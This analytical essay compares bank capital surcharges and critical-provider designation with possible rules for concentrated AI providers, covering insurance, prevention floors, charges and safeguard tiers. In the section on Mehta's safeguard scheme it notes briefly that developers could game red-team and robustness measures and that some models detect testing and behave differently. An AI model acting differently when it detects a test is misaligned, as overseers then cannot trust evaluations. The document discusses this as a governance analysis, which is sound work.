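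A few individual indicators did change. Banks close to a higher surcharge increased their holdings of securities for trading or sale by 18.7 percentage points less than other banks. But this result disappeared when the researchers changed how they controlled for differences between banks, and they warned against relying on it. Two or three of their 48 such estimates could be expected to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Four were, and two of those showed that banks just above a threshold were growing faster.

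Only 36 of the study's observations were close to a higher surcharge, which is too few to rule out an effect of the incentive. Scores grew by about 4 percent a year on average, and the data are compatible with anything from no growth near a threshold to growth more than 50 percent faster than that average. The evidence on the US method is weaker still, with eight banks and at most 40 observations.

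Global totals are consistent with the main result. Between 2013 and 2021, the sample's total exposures grew by 48.5 percent and assets in custody by 108.5 percent, while derivatives traded outside exchanges fell by 9.7 percent. Migueis and Peirce concluded that the surcharge had not meaningfully limited the growth of large international banks. But the totals also include banks that pay no surcharge, so they can't show what the G-SIBs would have done without it.

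### Smaller in December

Banks can lower their scores without making lasting changes to their business. Most of the indicators are measured on a single date, usually 31 December, so a bank can shrink them for a few weeks and let them grow again in January. Researchers call this window dressing.

A small drop in a bank's score can greatly reduce the capital it must hold. Suppose the invented bank had a score of 331 instead of 287, still with 5 percent of the world's derivatives. Cutting its derivatives by 6 percent would lower the score by about two points, to 329. That would move the bank from bucket 3 to bucket 2 and reduce its required capital by €4 billion. The indicator measures the face value of the contracts, even when they offset one another, so the bank could make this cut by cancelling matching pairs, without becoming much safer.

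Migueis and Peirce review three studies that found this behaviour. Behn and colleagues reported that G-SIBs reduce a range of activities at the end of the year to lower their surcharges. Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik found that banks shrink their balance sheets at year-end, especially their derivatives and their dealings with other financial firms. Berry, Khan and Rezende found that US G-SIBs lower their surcharges by reducing derivatives in the last quarter.

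These results are compatible with the weak effects near the thresholds. If a bank trims its derivatives by the same proportion every December, its year-end figures will still grow at an ordinary rate, so comparing them won't reveal the trimming. Together, the studies suggest that banks adjust the measured figures more readily than they reduce the danger those figures stand for. An AI regulator that used a single known date to measure customers' dependence would invite the same response.

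### Failure risk and lending

The evidence on whether G-SIBs became sturdier is more favourable. Goel, Lewrick and Mathur found in 2019 that these banks had become less likely to get into distress after the surcharge was introduced, and argued that their systemic importance had probably declined too. Behn and Schramm found that banks took less risk after regulators named them as G-SIBs, and Violon and colleagues found that the banks' balance sheets grew more slowly.

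In later work, Goel, Lewrick and Mathur found that less profitable banks shrank when their surcharges rose, while profitable ones continued to become more systemically important. A profitable hub may simply accept the surcharge as a cost of growth. A charge meant to discourage concentration among fast-growing AI companies may therefore not work well, though those companies would still be better protected if the money were spent on safeguards.

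Higher capital could also have hurt borrowers. Favara, Ivanov and Rezende found that US G-SIBs lent less to companies after the surcharge, but that total lending to companies did not fall because borrowers went to other banks. A regulator of hubs would hope for roughly this result, as long as the other banks are sound. Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang also found that G-SIBs lent less, but attributed most of the drop to stricter supervision.

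Their finding shows a problem with most of this research. Besides the surcharge, the Financial Stability Board lists three other sets of requirements for G-SIBs: a minimum amount of debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails, resolution planning, and tougher supervision of how the bank manages risk. A study that compares banks before and after they join the list therefore measures the combined effect of the surcharge and these other requirements.

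The Financial Stability Board's evaluation of the too-big-to-fail reforms, completed in 2021, has the same limitation. It concluded that the reforms had made large banks more resilient and had brought society more benefits than costs, although obstacles to closing a failing bank remained. The Board had coordinated the reforms, so it had a stake in the result. All this evidence makes it plausible that G-SIBs became safer, but how much of the improvement came from the surcharge is unknown.

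### A simulation in which the surcharge barely helped

A simulation can separate the surcharge's effects from those of other reforms, but only in an artificial economy. *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk* (Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner, 2016) simulates an economy of households, firms and banks. Firms borrow from banks to pay wages, and banks borrow from one another when they run short of cash. When a firm goes bankrupt, its bank takes losses, which can spread to other banks.

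The researchers compared three rules. The first was an older requirement for common equity of 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. The second raised this to 4.5 percent and added the Basel surcharge. The third was a tax on interbank transactions that increase systemic risk. Under both capital rules, chains of failure could reach 20 banks. The surcharge version barely reduced losses, whereas the tax nearly eliminated large ones.

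This comparison tests more than the surcharge, because the basic requirement more than doubled at the same time. Even together, the two changes had almost no effect on losses and left the volume of lending between banks unchanged. This is probably because the requirements seldom constrained the banks in the model. If so, the result is weak evidence about a surcharge in a system where requirements do constrain banks.

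The second experiment, which doubled and tripled the surcharge, is more informative. Average losses fell, mainly because banks lent less to each other. That lending shrank by roughly the same factor as the losses. Chains of bankruptcies among firms also grew longer, because banks that had suffered losses cut their lending to meet the higher requirement, and firms that depended on those loans then failed.

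In a third experiment, the researchers changed what the score measured and adjusted the surcharges so that lending stayed about equal. A score based only on what a bank owed other banks reduced the largest losses, while one based only on what other banks owed it did not, and made medium-sized losses more common. The German simulation had found the same difference between borrowing and lending. Basel gives borrowing and lending the same weight, so on this evidence part of the surcharge falls on banks that are exposed to a crisis but would not spread it.

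Some of the model's assumptions work against the surcharge and others favour it. Lenders to a failed bank lose everything instead of recovering part of their money, which makes contagion more severe. The model also leaves out two of the five categories, because it has no cross-border business or complex products. But it recalculates scores at every step, without the real rule's two-year delay, and its banks do no window dressing. Poledna and colleagues show that a surcharge can disappoint even when regulators keep it up to date, but their model is too simplified to show that the real one has failed.

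### Growth, inflation and the 2026 reform

Banks object mainly to the US rule's fixed coefficients. A Basel score is a share of a total, so it stays the same if every bank grows at the same rate. A Method 2 score is based mostly on dollar amounts, so inflation and economic growth push it up.

Suppose a bank has a score of 500, of which 100 comes from the short-term funding ratio, and the bank grows by 5 percent a year along with the economy. After ten years the ratio still adds 100 points, but the other 400 points have grown to 652. The total of 752 raises the surcharge from 2.5 to 4 percent, although the bank is no larger relative to the economy.

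The Federal Reserve recognised this problem in 2015 and promised to re-evaluate the framework periodically. It did not do so until 2026, according to the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026). The Forum represents the largest US banks, but the arithmetic behind its objection is sound, because twice the damage is no harder to bear in an economy twice as large.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to adjust the coefficients every year for inflation and real growth. It also proposed a one-time cut to make up for the years without such adjustments. According to PolicyRisk (2026), the Fed would divide the fixed coefficients by 1.2, because Method 2 scores had grown by 20 percentage points more than Method 1 scores since late 2019. For the bank in the example, the one-time cut alone would lower the score from 752 to 643 and the surcharge from 4 to 3.5 percent.

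The annual adjustment is easier to defend than the one-time cut. If finance grows faster than the economy, a score indexed to the economy still rises, as it should. Method 1 measures each bank against other large banks, so if all of them had become more dangerous since 2019, their Method 1 scores would not have risen. The Fed's calculation for the one-time cut would then count the extra danger as ordinary growth.

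The big banks wanted a larger cut. In the Financial Services Forum's *Financial Trade Associations Support Effort to Improve GSIB Surcharge*, the Forum and the Bank Policy Institute asked the Fed to account for all growth since the period covered by the data behind the 2015 rule, not just growth since 2019. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the cut and argued that G-SIBs should hold more capital than they do now.

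*Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, a commentary on Risk.net, took a position between the two. It accepted that the coefficients, which are based on data from 2011 to 2013, needed an update, but objected that a uniform cut of one-sixth had no connection to the original method. The Fed had listed a simple update of the old data as an alternative. The objection is about discipline as much as the level of capital, because if a regulator can replace the method when scores rise, banks have a reason to lobby for a new method instead of reducing the risk.

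The proposal would also average some indicators to reduce temporary distortions, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Averaging over a longer period would make window dressing harder, because a bank would have to stay smaller for longer to lower its score by the same amount.

Banks disagreed about another change, the Fed's proposal to stop dividing short-term funding by risk-weighted assets. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change. Under the current formula, a bank with a large loan book can have a lot of short-term funding and still have a low ratio. Without the division, the amount would matter more than the proportion, which would tend to favour smaller banks that rely heavily on such funding. Any formula for comparing AI hubs would also favour some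 over others, and the hubs would probably know better than the regulator which of them would gain or lose.

The surcharge reform is part of a wider relaxation of capital requirements. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that the rules US regulators have proposed or finalised since 2025 would together reduce the capital that banks must hold. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on plans to complete the new capital rules. The Fed was then still preparing to finalise the surcharge framework, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, so the 2015 coefficients remained in force.

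## What could take the place of capital for an AI hub

The extra capital required by a surcharge absorbs a bank's losses. Because bank owners find capital expensive, the requirement also discourages them from making the bank more dangerous to others. An AI hub might need a separate tool for each purpose, because money set aside for victims doesn't make a model safer, and a charge can discourage risk without the money being held in reserve.

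### Losses that money can cover

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that capital has no counterpart for harm by AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as sending payments or changing code. The two Federal Reserve economists begin with the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the share lost and the amount owed. Their version for agents is

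expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is the number of records, accounts or systems the action can reach. Severity is lower if someone can detect and repair the damage in time.

A bank would then hold capital against losses far above the expected ones. Nagaraj and Lee see three obstacles to doing the same for agents. First, bank losses are all in money, but one session with an agent might leak customer records, misdirect funds and break a regulation, and there is no agreed way to measure these harms on a single scale. Second, capital can cover a loss wherever it arises, but safeguards for agents are not interchangeable, so spare hours of human review can't be converted into the ability to undo a change. Third, nobody can take back stolen data in the way that a later payment can make good a loss of money.

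Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detection and repair cannot bring the risk of irreversible harm below a set limit, however large the budget. Only prevention can, for instance by never giving the agent permission to make the dangerous transfer. The proof assumes that human review cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens, but they count a separate confirmation before a large payment as prevention. Their result is therefore about controls that work after the fact, and it leaves room for human approval beforehand.

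The case against capital is weaker for some harms than for others. Courts routinely put a price on injuries and privacy breaches. Nagaraj and Lee point out that such a price contains a value judgement, but a regulator can make that judgement openly. Safeguards are not interchangeable, but a developer can hold money as well. Some irreversible harms can also be compensated. One of Nagaraj and Lee's examples is an irrevocable payment to the wrong account. The bank can't get it back, but the developer could repay the victim in full. Money is inadequate for a narrower set of harms, such as mass deaths, the spread of dangerous knowledge, or damage larger than anyone can pay for.

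Most outages fall outside that set. Suppose a developer's service is down for two days and each of its 10,000 business customers loses $20,000 a day, for a total of $400 million. If the developer is liable and can pay, its customers stay solvent and can pay their own suppliers, so the compensation stops financial contagion just as bank capital does. But it doesn't restore the service, so a hospital that relied on the model still goes without it for two days.

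### What insurers will and won't cover

A regulator could require developers to buy insurance or prove that they have enough funds of their own. Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 customers of one developer each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are unrelated, their insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If every failure comes from the same fault at the developer, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much money on hand to cover the common fault.

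Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers. They advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider, because that risk is currently uninsurable. A provider is a hub because its failure would cause such losses. The advice against covering them deserves some weight, since several of the contributors work for insurers or for a company that specialises in AI insurance, and so have an interest in selling cover.

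Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about other AI risks. Insurers now carry most of the exposure through ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit AI cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data on incidents and build common models of catastrophes. For the largest losses, they suggest government guarantees, an insurer owned jointly by the frontier developers, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

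Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, put the upper limit of commercial cover for a single company at about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay that much themselves. Trout thought that a sudden liability of this size would probably bankrupt the smaller developers and might bankrupt OpenAI. That assessment used mid-2025 figures, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown enormously since. Existing policies would be little help, because they almost certainly exclude the failure of critical infrastructure.

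Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance covering only specified catastrophes. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects no offers much beyond $500 million. The government would then have to encourage developers to form their own joint insurer, or force insurance companies to provide cover together. The US nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer.

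The closest match to bank capital would be to let each developer hold a minimum amount of its own assets. Trout opposes both this and captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A rich developer could meet either requirement without any outsider examining its safety. By contrast, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. The objection is strong if insurance is the only source of supervision. But banks also hold their own capital, and supervisors inspect them separately. An AI regulator could inspect developers in the same way.

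Pricing would be hard even for a diligent insurer. Nagaraj and Lee give an example, with invented numbers, in which an attack makes harmful actions more likely, harder to repair and wider in reach at the same time. Expected harm was 2.1 times what an insurer would get by multiplying the three averages, and one episode in a thousand did more than 210 times the average damage. An insurer who looked only at ordinary years would underestimate harm in a similar way.

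### Why each firm prevents too little

Even if a hub fully compensates its customers, it could harm people who have no claim against it. Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much firms under-invest in prevention as a result. In their model, a security breach can spread from firm to firm, and each firm chooses what fraction of its own risk to remove. Prevention gets more expensive as the fraction rises.

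A firm's reach, z, adds up all the routes by which a breach there could hit others:

z = 1 + t × n₁ + t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ + …

The 1 stands for the firm itself, n₁ is the number of firms it can infect directly, n₂ is the number of two-step routes, and so on. The contagion strength t is below 1, so longer routes count for less. Network researchers call z the firm's Katz centrality. When contagion is strong, Katz centrality ranks firms nearly the same way as the eigenvector centrality that worked best in the German simulation.

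The prevention that is best for everyone is

b × z

where b is the loss from a breach times the basic breach rate, divided by a cost factor for prevention. The firm itself chooses only

b × m

where m is 1 plus the routes that lead back to the firm. It protects itself against breaches that return to it and ignores those that end elsewhere. The shortfall is b × (z − m), so it grows with the firm's reach to others.

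In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, b is 0.125 and t is 0.12. With these values, a provider that can infect 20 customers, none of which can infect anyone else, has z = 1 + 0.12 × 20 = 3.4 and m = 1. It removes 12.5 percent of its risk when it should remove 42.5 percent. If each customer can infect five further firms, there are 100 two-step routes and z rises to 4.84, so the provider should remove 60.5 percent, but it still chooses to remove 12.5 percent.

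Appeals to cooperate would not help in this model, because a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. Even if all the others promised to invest more, the firm would have no reason to do the same. The remaining options are to cut the links or to set a prevention floor, a required minimum of measures that make a breach less likely. Nagaraj and Lee recommend scaling the floor to each firm's centrality.

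In a test on 200 simulated firms, each able to infect six others on average, the floor reduced expected harm by 39.1 percent compared with what firms chose for themselves. This figure excludes the extra spending on prevention. With the reported parameters, that spending equals nearly two-thirds of the harm avoided, so harm and prevention costs together fall by only about 14 percent.

The simulation also compares a targeted floor only with no floor, so it doesn't show how much the targeting contributes. A rough estimate from the published averages is that expected harm would fall by about 35 percent if every firm had to remove 43 percent of its risk, which is about the average under the targeted floor. Most of the gain therefore comes from requiring more prevention, and little from placing it at the most central firms. This is probably because the firms differed only moderately in reach. Targeting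 should help more in a network with a few dominant hubs, but the simulation didn't include one.

Nagaraj and Lee warn that all their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has calibrated the model to real firms, so the 39.1 percent shows how the mechanism works but a regulator could not use it as a forecast. The direction of the shortfall is more reliable, because it depends only on breaches spreading and firms not paying for the harm to others.

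### A charge without a reserve

Nagaraj and Lee deny that AI harm has any counterpart to capital, but they also call for a charge that rises with reliance on a shared provider, which they compare to the G-SIB surcharge. These positions are consistent because they object to using money as a buffer, whereas a charge can change behaviour even if the proceeds could never repair the damage.

In their model, a charge can produce the same result as the floor. Suppose the provider with 20 customers must pay 0.6 if it removes none of its original risk, and proportionally less as it removes more. This charge equals the expected harm to the customers, and it leads the provider to remove 42.5 percent of the risk instead of 12.5 percent.

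To set the charge, however, the regulator again needs a common unit to express the loss from a breach as a single figure, so someone has to decide what a leaked medical record is worth in money. The regulator must also know what prevention costs. If prevention costs twice as much as the regulator believes, the same charge gets the provider to remove only about 21 percent of its risk. A floor would still make the provider remove 42.5 percent, at twice the expected cost. A charge is therefore easier to defend for outages, where too little prevention means larger bills, and a floor is easier to defend for harm that nobody can undo.

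### Safeguards in place of capital

If a hub can't hold capital against irreversible harm, a regulator could instead demand more safeguards as the hub's systems become more dangerous. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, sets out such a scheme, with three measures, for models that developers use inside their own companies. These models are often the most capable, and few rules apply to them.

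Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems.

Cumulative red-team hours measure how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its weaknesses. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent of the developer and has deeper access to the model. The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model follows its safety rules under hostile prompts and during long tasks.

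Mehta applies the measures to a hypothetical model that about 400 researchers use inside one company. The model can also write to a system that feeds the company's public products.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Red-team hours | 360 internal + 196 contracted + 32 from a government institute | 588 | At least 1,000 |
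| Robustness score | Standard set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The best estimates for autonomy and reach were only 0.70 and 0.15, which would have kept the model out of the top tier. But the company had disclosed little about what the model could do, so the scheme used the upper end of the plausible range. Only 588 of the testers' 1,680 hours counted. As a result, instead of holding extra capital as a bank would, the company must isolate the model further, suspend its access to the production system, stop adding users and pay for an independent evaluation.

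Developers that matter most to the rest of the industry would face stricter requirements across all their models. Requirements would also tighten when capabilities across the industry rise quickly, much like a rule that requires banks to hold more capital during credit booms.

Training compute is the easiest input to verify, but it is a poor measure of how many people depend on a model. Suppose a model trained with a hundredth of the compute in the example becomes the most widely used in the world. With a reach of 1 and an autonomy of 0.5, its compute-at-risk is 1.5 × 10²⁴, or 3 percent of the top-tier threshold. The formula would miss that hub, partly because Mehta designed it for internal systems. Another drawback, shared with the Basel score, is that no score changes if every model doubles its users, because reach is scored relative to the industry leader.

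Developers could also game the measures. In the example, the company is 412 weighted hours short of the threshold. An hour by its own testers counts for 0.3, so it could close the gap with about 1,370 more internal hours and no more outside testing. Hours measure effort, and a thousand hours of repeating old attacks may find nothing. Mehta recognises this and suggests discounting repeated tests. The robustness score has a deeper problem, because a developer can train its model on the kinds of tasks in the test, and some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

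Mehta borrows remedies from banking, where regulators caught banks choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. An auditor would assign autonomy and reach from standard tables, and the developer would have to publish its own estimates next to the standard ones. These remedies should reduce disagreement about what the scores mean. They can't establish that a model scoring 0.75 is safer in practice than one scoring 0.62, and the paper contains no experiments. Mehta concedes that the scheme could look rigorous and so give false assurance, and wants to test it in exercises before anyone relies on the numbers.

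### A hub with twenty times the dependents

A regulator could start from the expected harm rather than invent a score, as the Federal Reserve did when it required equal expected damage from hub banks and a reference bank. Suppose a reference developer has 500 business customers and a 2 percent chance of a severe outage each year, while a hub has 10,000 customers. If damage is proportional to the number of customers, the hub's failure would do twenty times as much damage, so its chance of a severe outage should be at most 0.1 percent a year.

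For a bank, the next step is to look up how much capital makes failure twenty times less likely. With the invented loss figures used earlier for banks, the answer would be about 6.5 percentage points. No such table exists for AI hubs, and the obvious safeguard, a second data centre, may not reduce the risk enough. Suppose the hub also starts with a 2 percent chance of an outage, of which 1.5 points come from faults at its data centre and 0.5 points from faults in software that it would run at any site. With a second, independent data centre, the chance of site faults at both falls to about 0.02 percent, but the 0.5 points from software remain. The total is then about 0.52 percent, which makes an outage about four times less likely rather than twenty, and a third site would make almost no difference.

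The factor of twenty is uncertain too. If half of the hub's customers could switch to another provider within minutes and none of the reference developer's could, the factor would be ten. If one other firm depended on each of the hub's customers, and none depended on the reference developer's, it would be forty. The regulator would therefore need to know who depends on the hub indirectly, how long each could do without it, and how much an hour of interruption would cost them. It would need separate estimates for shared flaws, breaches and withdrawals, because a measure that prevents one may do nothing to prevent the others.

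Surveys supply only part of this information. A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53 percent of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, as reported by Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. That percentage roughly indicates how much firms depend on outside suppliers, but not how many of those systems would stop if one particular supplier failed, which is the number the method needs.

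### Fees that pay for supervision

The UK is already working on a charge for technology hubs, though only to recover the cost of overseeing them. In July 2026 the Treasury designated four companies, owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical to the financial sector. On 24 November the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority asked how they should recover their oversight costs (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

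The consultation, part of CP26/41, asks about the principles for charging, the quantity on which to base the fees, and how to structure and calculate them. The regulators have also asked the four companies, and others that expect designation, for data on their income from the relevant services. Replies are due by 19 January 2027. The FCA normally consults on fee policy in November and on the amounts to recover in spring (FCA, *CP25/33*, 2025), so a proposal for actual amounts is unlikely before spring 2027.

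Suppose oversight costs £10 million a year and regulators divide the bill among providers in proportion to their income. A provider with 40 percent of the income pays £4 million. If its failure would cost others £5 billion and it cuts the yearly chance of failure from 2 to 1 percent, expected harm falls by £50 million a year, but its fee stays at £4 million. A charge based on risk would have rewarded the improvement. Regulators could base the fees on something other than income, for example a measure that rises with risk, but the total would still depend on the cost of supervision rather than the harm.

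The fee is also limited to what the regime covers. Oversight extends only to the resilience of services for UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, so a hospital that depends on the same cloud has no effect on the fee. This is acceptable for a fee meant to pay supervisors, who may well reduce risk by finding problems, but the fee itself gives a provider no reason to become safer. Trout makes the same complaint about the US fund for oil spills, which collects a fixed tax per barrel however careful the company is, and considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

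### Hubs with nobody to charge

A fee based on income would be zero for software that nobody sells, such as the free programming language PHP. An estimated 70 percent of websites run on PHP, so a critical flaw in it could expose much of the web to attack at once.

The free libraries and connectors between applications and AI models are in the same position as PHP, which is ordinary web software. A strict prevention floor could make matters worse if volunteers abandoned a project and no one was left to repair software that was still in use.

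Money would have to flow to such hubs rather than from them. Auditing a widely used library, like correcting a flaw in a popular model, can save a lot for each dollar spent. The cloud companies and developers that build products on the library are the natural ones to pay, but they have little reason to volunteer, because a fix that one of them funds also protects its competitors. A regulator could collect a contribution from each and spend it on audits and maintenance, though a fix would still protect only the users who install it.

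Open-weight models usually have a developer, but after release the developer can't count the copies in use or switch them off. A charge at release would have to rely on a guess about future use. A charge on the companies that host the model for others could be based on actual use, although it would miss firms that run their own copies. Mehta wants to spare small and open-source projects from heavy requirements, which is sensible for most of them, but a project with two maintainers can still be a hub.

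### When users move away

Hubs will pass some of the cost on to their customers, and some customers will leave. After the surcharge on G-SIBs, companies that borrowed less from them found loans at other banks. Whether a similar shift would be good in AI depends on where the customers go and how fast damage grows with the number of customers who fail at the same time.

Whether a charge on using a hub reduces expected damage depends on how damage grows with the number of firms hit at once. Suppose 100 firms use a hub with a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a year, and the charge drives 20 of them to an uncharged provider with a 3 percent chance. If damage is proportional to the number of firms hit, expected damage doubles, because the expected number hit per year rises from 0.5 to 1.0. But if damage grows with the square of the number hit at once, because those firms can't help or replace one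 another, expected damage falls from 50 to 44.

Some providers not subject to the extra requirement for hubs will be abroad. Mehta expects uneven rules to create havens and proposes common minimum standards, which he thinks would achieve much even if only the United States, the EU and one other large jurisdiction adopted them. A minimum for every provider, with the extra requirement for hubs on top, would also limit the damage from moves to smaller providers within a country. If the minimum cut the smaller provider's chance of failure to 1 percent, the expected number of firms hit would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6, and expected damage under the square rule would fall to 36.

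## How financial regulators designate critical technology providers

A regulator has to decide which firms are hubs before it can demand more of them. Bank supervisors do this by calculating a score. For technology companies, British and European financial regulators formally designate individual suppliers as critical to finance, which places them under extra requirements. UK law calls these suppliers critical third parties, and EU law calls them critical ICT (information and communication technology) third-party providers. The term "critical providers" here covers both.

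These regimes deal with a common exposure that no bank can manage alone. A bank can check its own contract with Amazon Web Services, but it doesn't know how many competitors run their payment systems in the same data centre, and it has little power to make Amazon change anything. A regulator can find out which firms depend on Amazon and, after a designation, press the company directly.

### The UK test

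HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the legal test. The Treasury may designate a company only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the company's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. In judging this, it must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. Neither criterion has a numerical threshold.

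Substitutability, which makes up a fifth of a bank's Basel score, is not one of the two criteria. Suppose two companies each supply payment software to the same 40 banks. The banks could switch from the first company to a rival within an hour, but would need a year to switch from the second. The companies look identical under both criteria, although only a failure at the second could stop payments for long. The Treasury can still consider this difference when it judges the threat to stability, but the law doesn't specify how much weight the difference should carry.

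The three financial regulators (the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority) normally recommend a company for designation, though the Treasury can act without a recommendation. The Treasury writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury expects to decide within three months after that. It then designates the company through regulations that need no debate or vote in Parliament. The regulators review the list regularly and can recommend that the Treasury remove a company. Removal may take less time if everyone agrees.

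Six months is short compared with the time it took to set up the regime. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, began monitoring reliance on shared suppliers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could threaten stability unless regulators had more direct oversight. Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate suppliers in 2023, the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, and the Treasury made the first designations in July 2026. None of today's leading language models existed when the monitoring began. However, most of the nine years went into building the regime, and the Treasury named its second group of companies only four months after the first.

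### Nine companies and their duties

The first four designations covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The law sets no limit on the number of designations, according to the government's press release *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five more firms on 17 November. BlackRock sells an investment management platform called Aladdin, and Bloomberg supplies market data. Bottomline and Form3 provide payment technology, and Broadridge processes securities trades and sends documents to investors.

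The Treasury designates a legal entity, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, but the regulators oversee only the services whose disruption could harm the financial system. The Treasury tells the company in a letter which of its services count as material. The regulators review those services from time to time and can change the selection.

A designated company must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. For example, it must act with integrity, manage its risks effectively and deal openly with regulators. More detailed rules cover governance, cybersecurity, changes to systems and the company's own suppliers. The company must also map the people, technology and suppliers that each critical service needs, and prepare for the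 end of the service.

To show that these arrangements work, the company must test whether it could keep its critical services running through severe but plausible disruptions, and send the regulators a written self-assessment within three months of designation and every year thereafter. When a serious incident occurs, it must send an initial report, updates and a final report, and inform the affected customers as well as the regulators. According to Claims Journal (2024), the regulators can also commission an expert to collect information from inside the company, as they already do with banks.

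Regulators can publicly censure a company that breaks the rules, or restrict its services to financial firms. Restricting services is the more serious power, but it's hard to use, because barring a large cloud company from serving banks would cause the kind of disruption that the designation was supposed to prevent. The threat is therefore least credible against the most important providers. A bank supervisor can apply pressure in smaller steps, for instance by limiting dividends while the bank stays open.

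Designation could also attract customers to a hub if they took it for a seal of approval. Rachel Blake, the minister responsible, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that designation implied no judgement about the quality, security or reliability of a provider's services, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). The regulators' rules also forbid providers to present designation as an endorsement. Banks might still prefer a supplier that the Bank of England inspects, and they would have some reason to, so the regime could make hubs both safer and larger.

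### The EU's two steps

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. Three European authorities, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, collect these registers and use them to decide which providers are critical, as described in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers give the authorities a more systematic starting point than the UK's case-by-case judgement, though they are an incomplete record of who depends on whom.

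*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the criteria. In the first step, a provider must pass several tests, and failing any of them normally ends the assessment. The provider must serve at least 10 percent of the firms in a category of financial firms, such as insurers, and its customers must hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets. Only services that support critical or important functions count, so a chatbot that helps staff write emails would not. The provider must also serve systemically important institutions and be hard to replace.

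A provider has to pass every test, so a very high result on one can't make up for a low result on another. The table shows three invented providers that serve only insurers. The last column averages the two shares, as the Basel score would if it gave them equal weight.

| Provider | Share of insurers served | Share of insurers' assets | Passes both tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 4% | No | 9.5% |
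| B | 3% | 40% | No | 21.5% |
| C | 12% | 11% | Yes | 11.5% |

Provider B, which supports a few giant insurers with 40 percent of the assets, would rank first in a Basel-style system. The EU's tests eliminate it at the first step, while C goes on to the second. This could matter for AI if the largest financial firms adopt a model for critical work well before small ones do. But the EU's tests have no cap like the one on substitutability in the Basel score, so a provider that dominates one service can't avoid designation that way.

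The second step requires more judgement. The authorities consider how severe a disruption would be, how much the provider's customers depend on one another, and which critical functions rely on the provider directly or through subcontractors. They then notify the provider, which has six weeks to object.

In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, with 19 companies. It includes data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms as well as cloud providers, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists IBM, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services and the London Stock Exchange Group among the companies.

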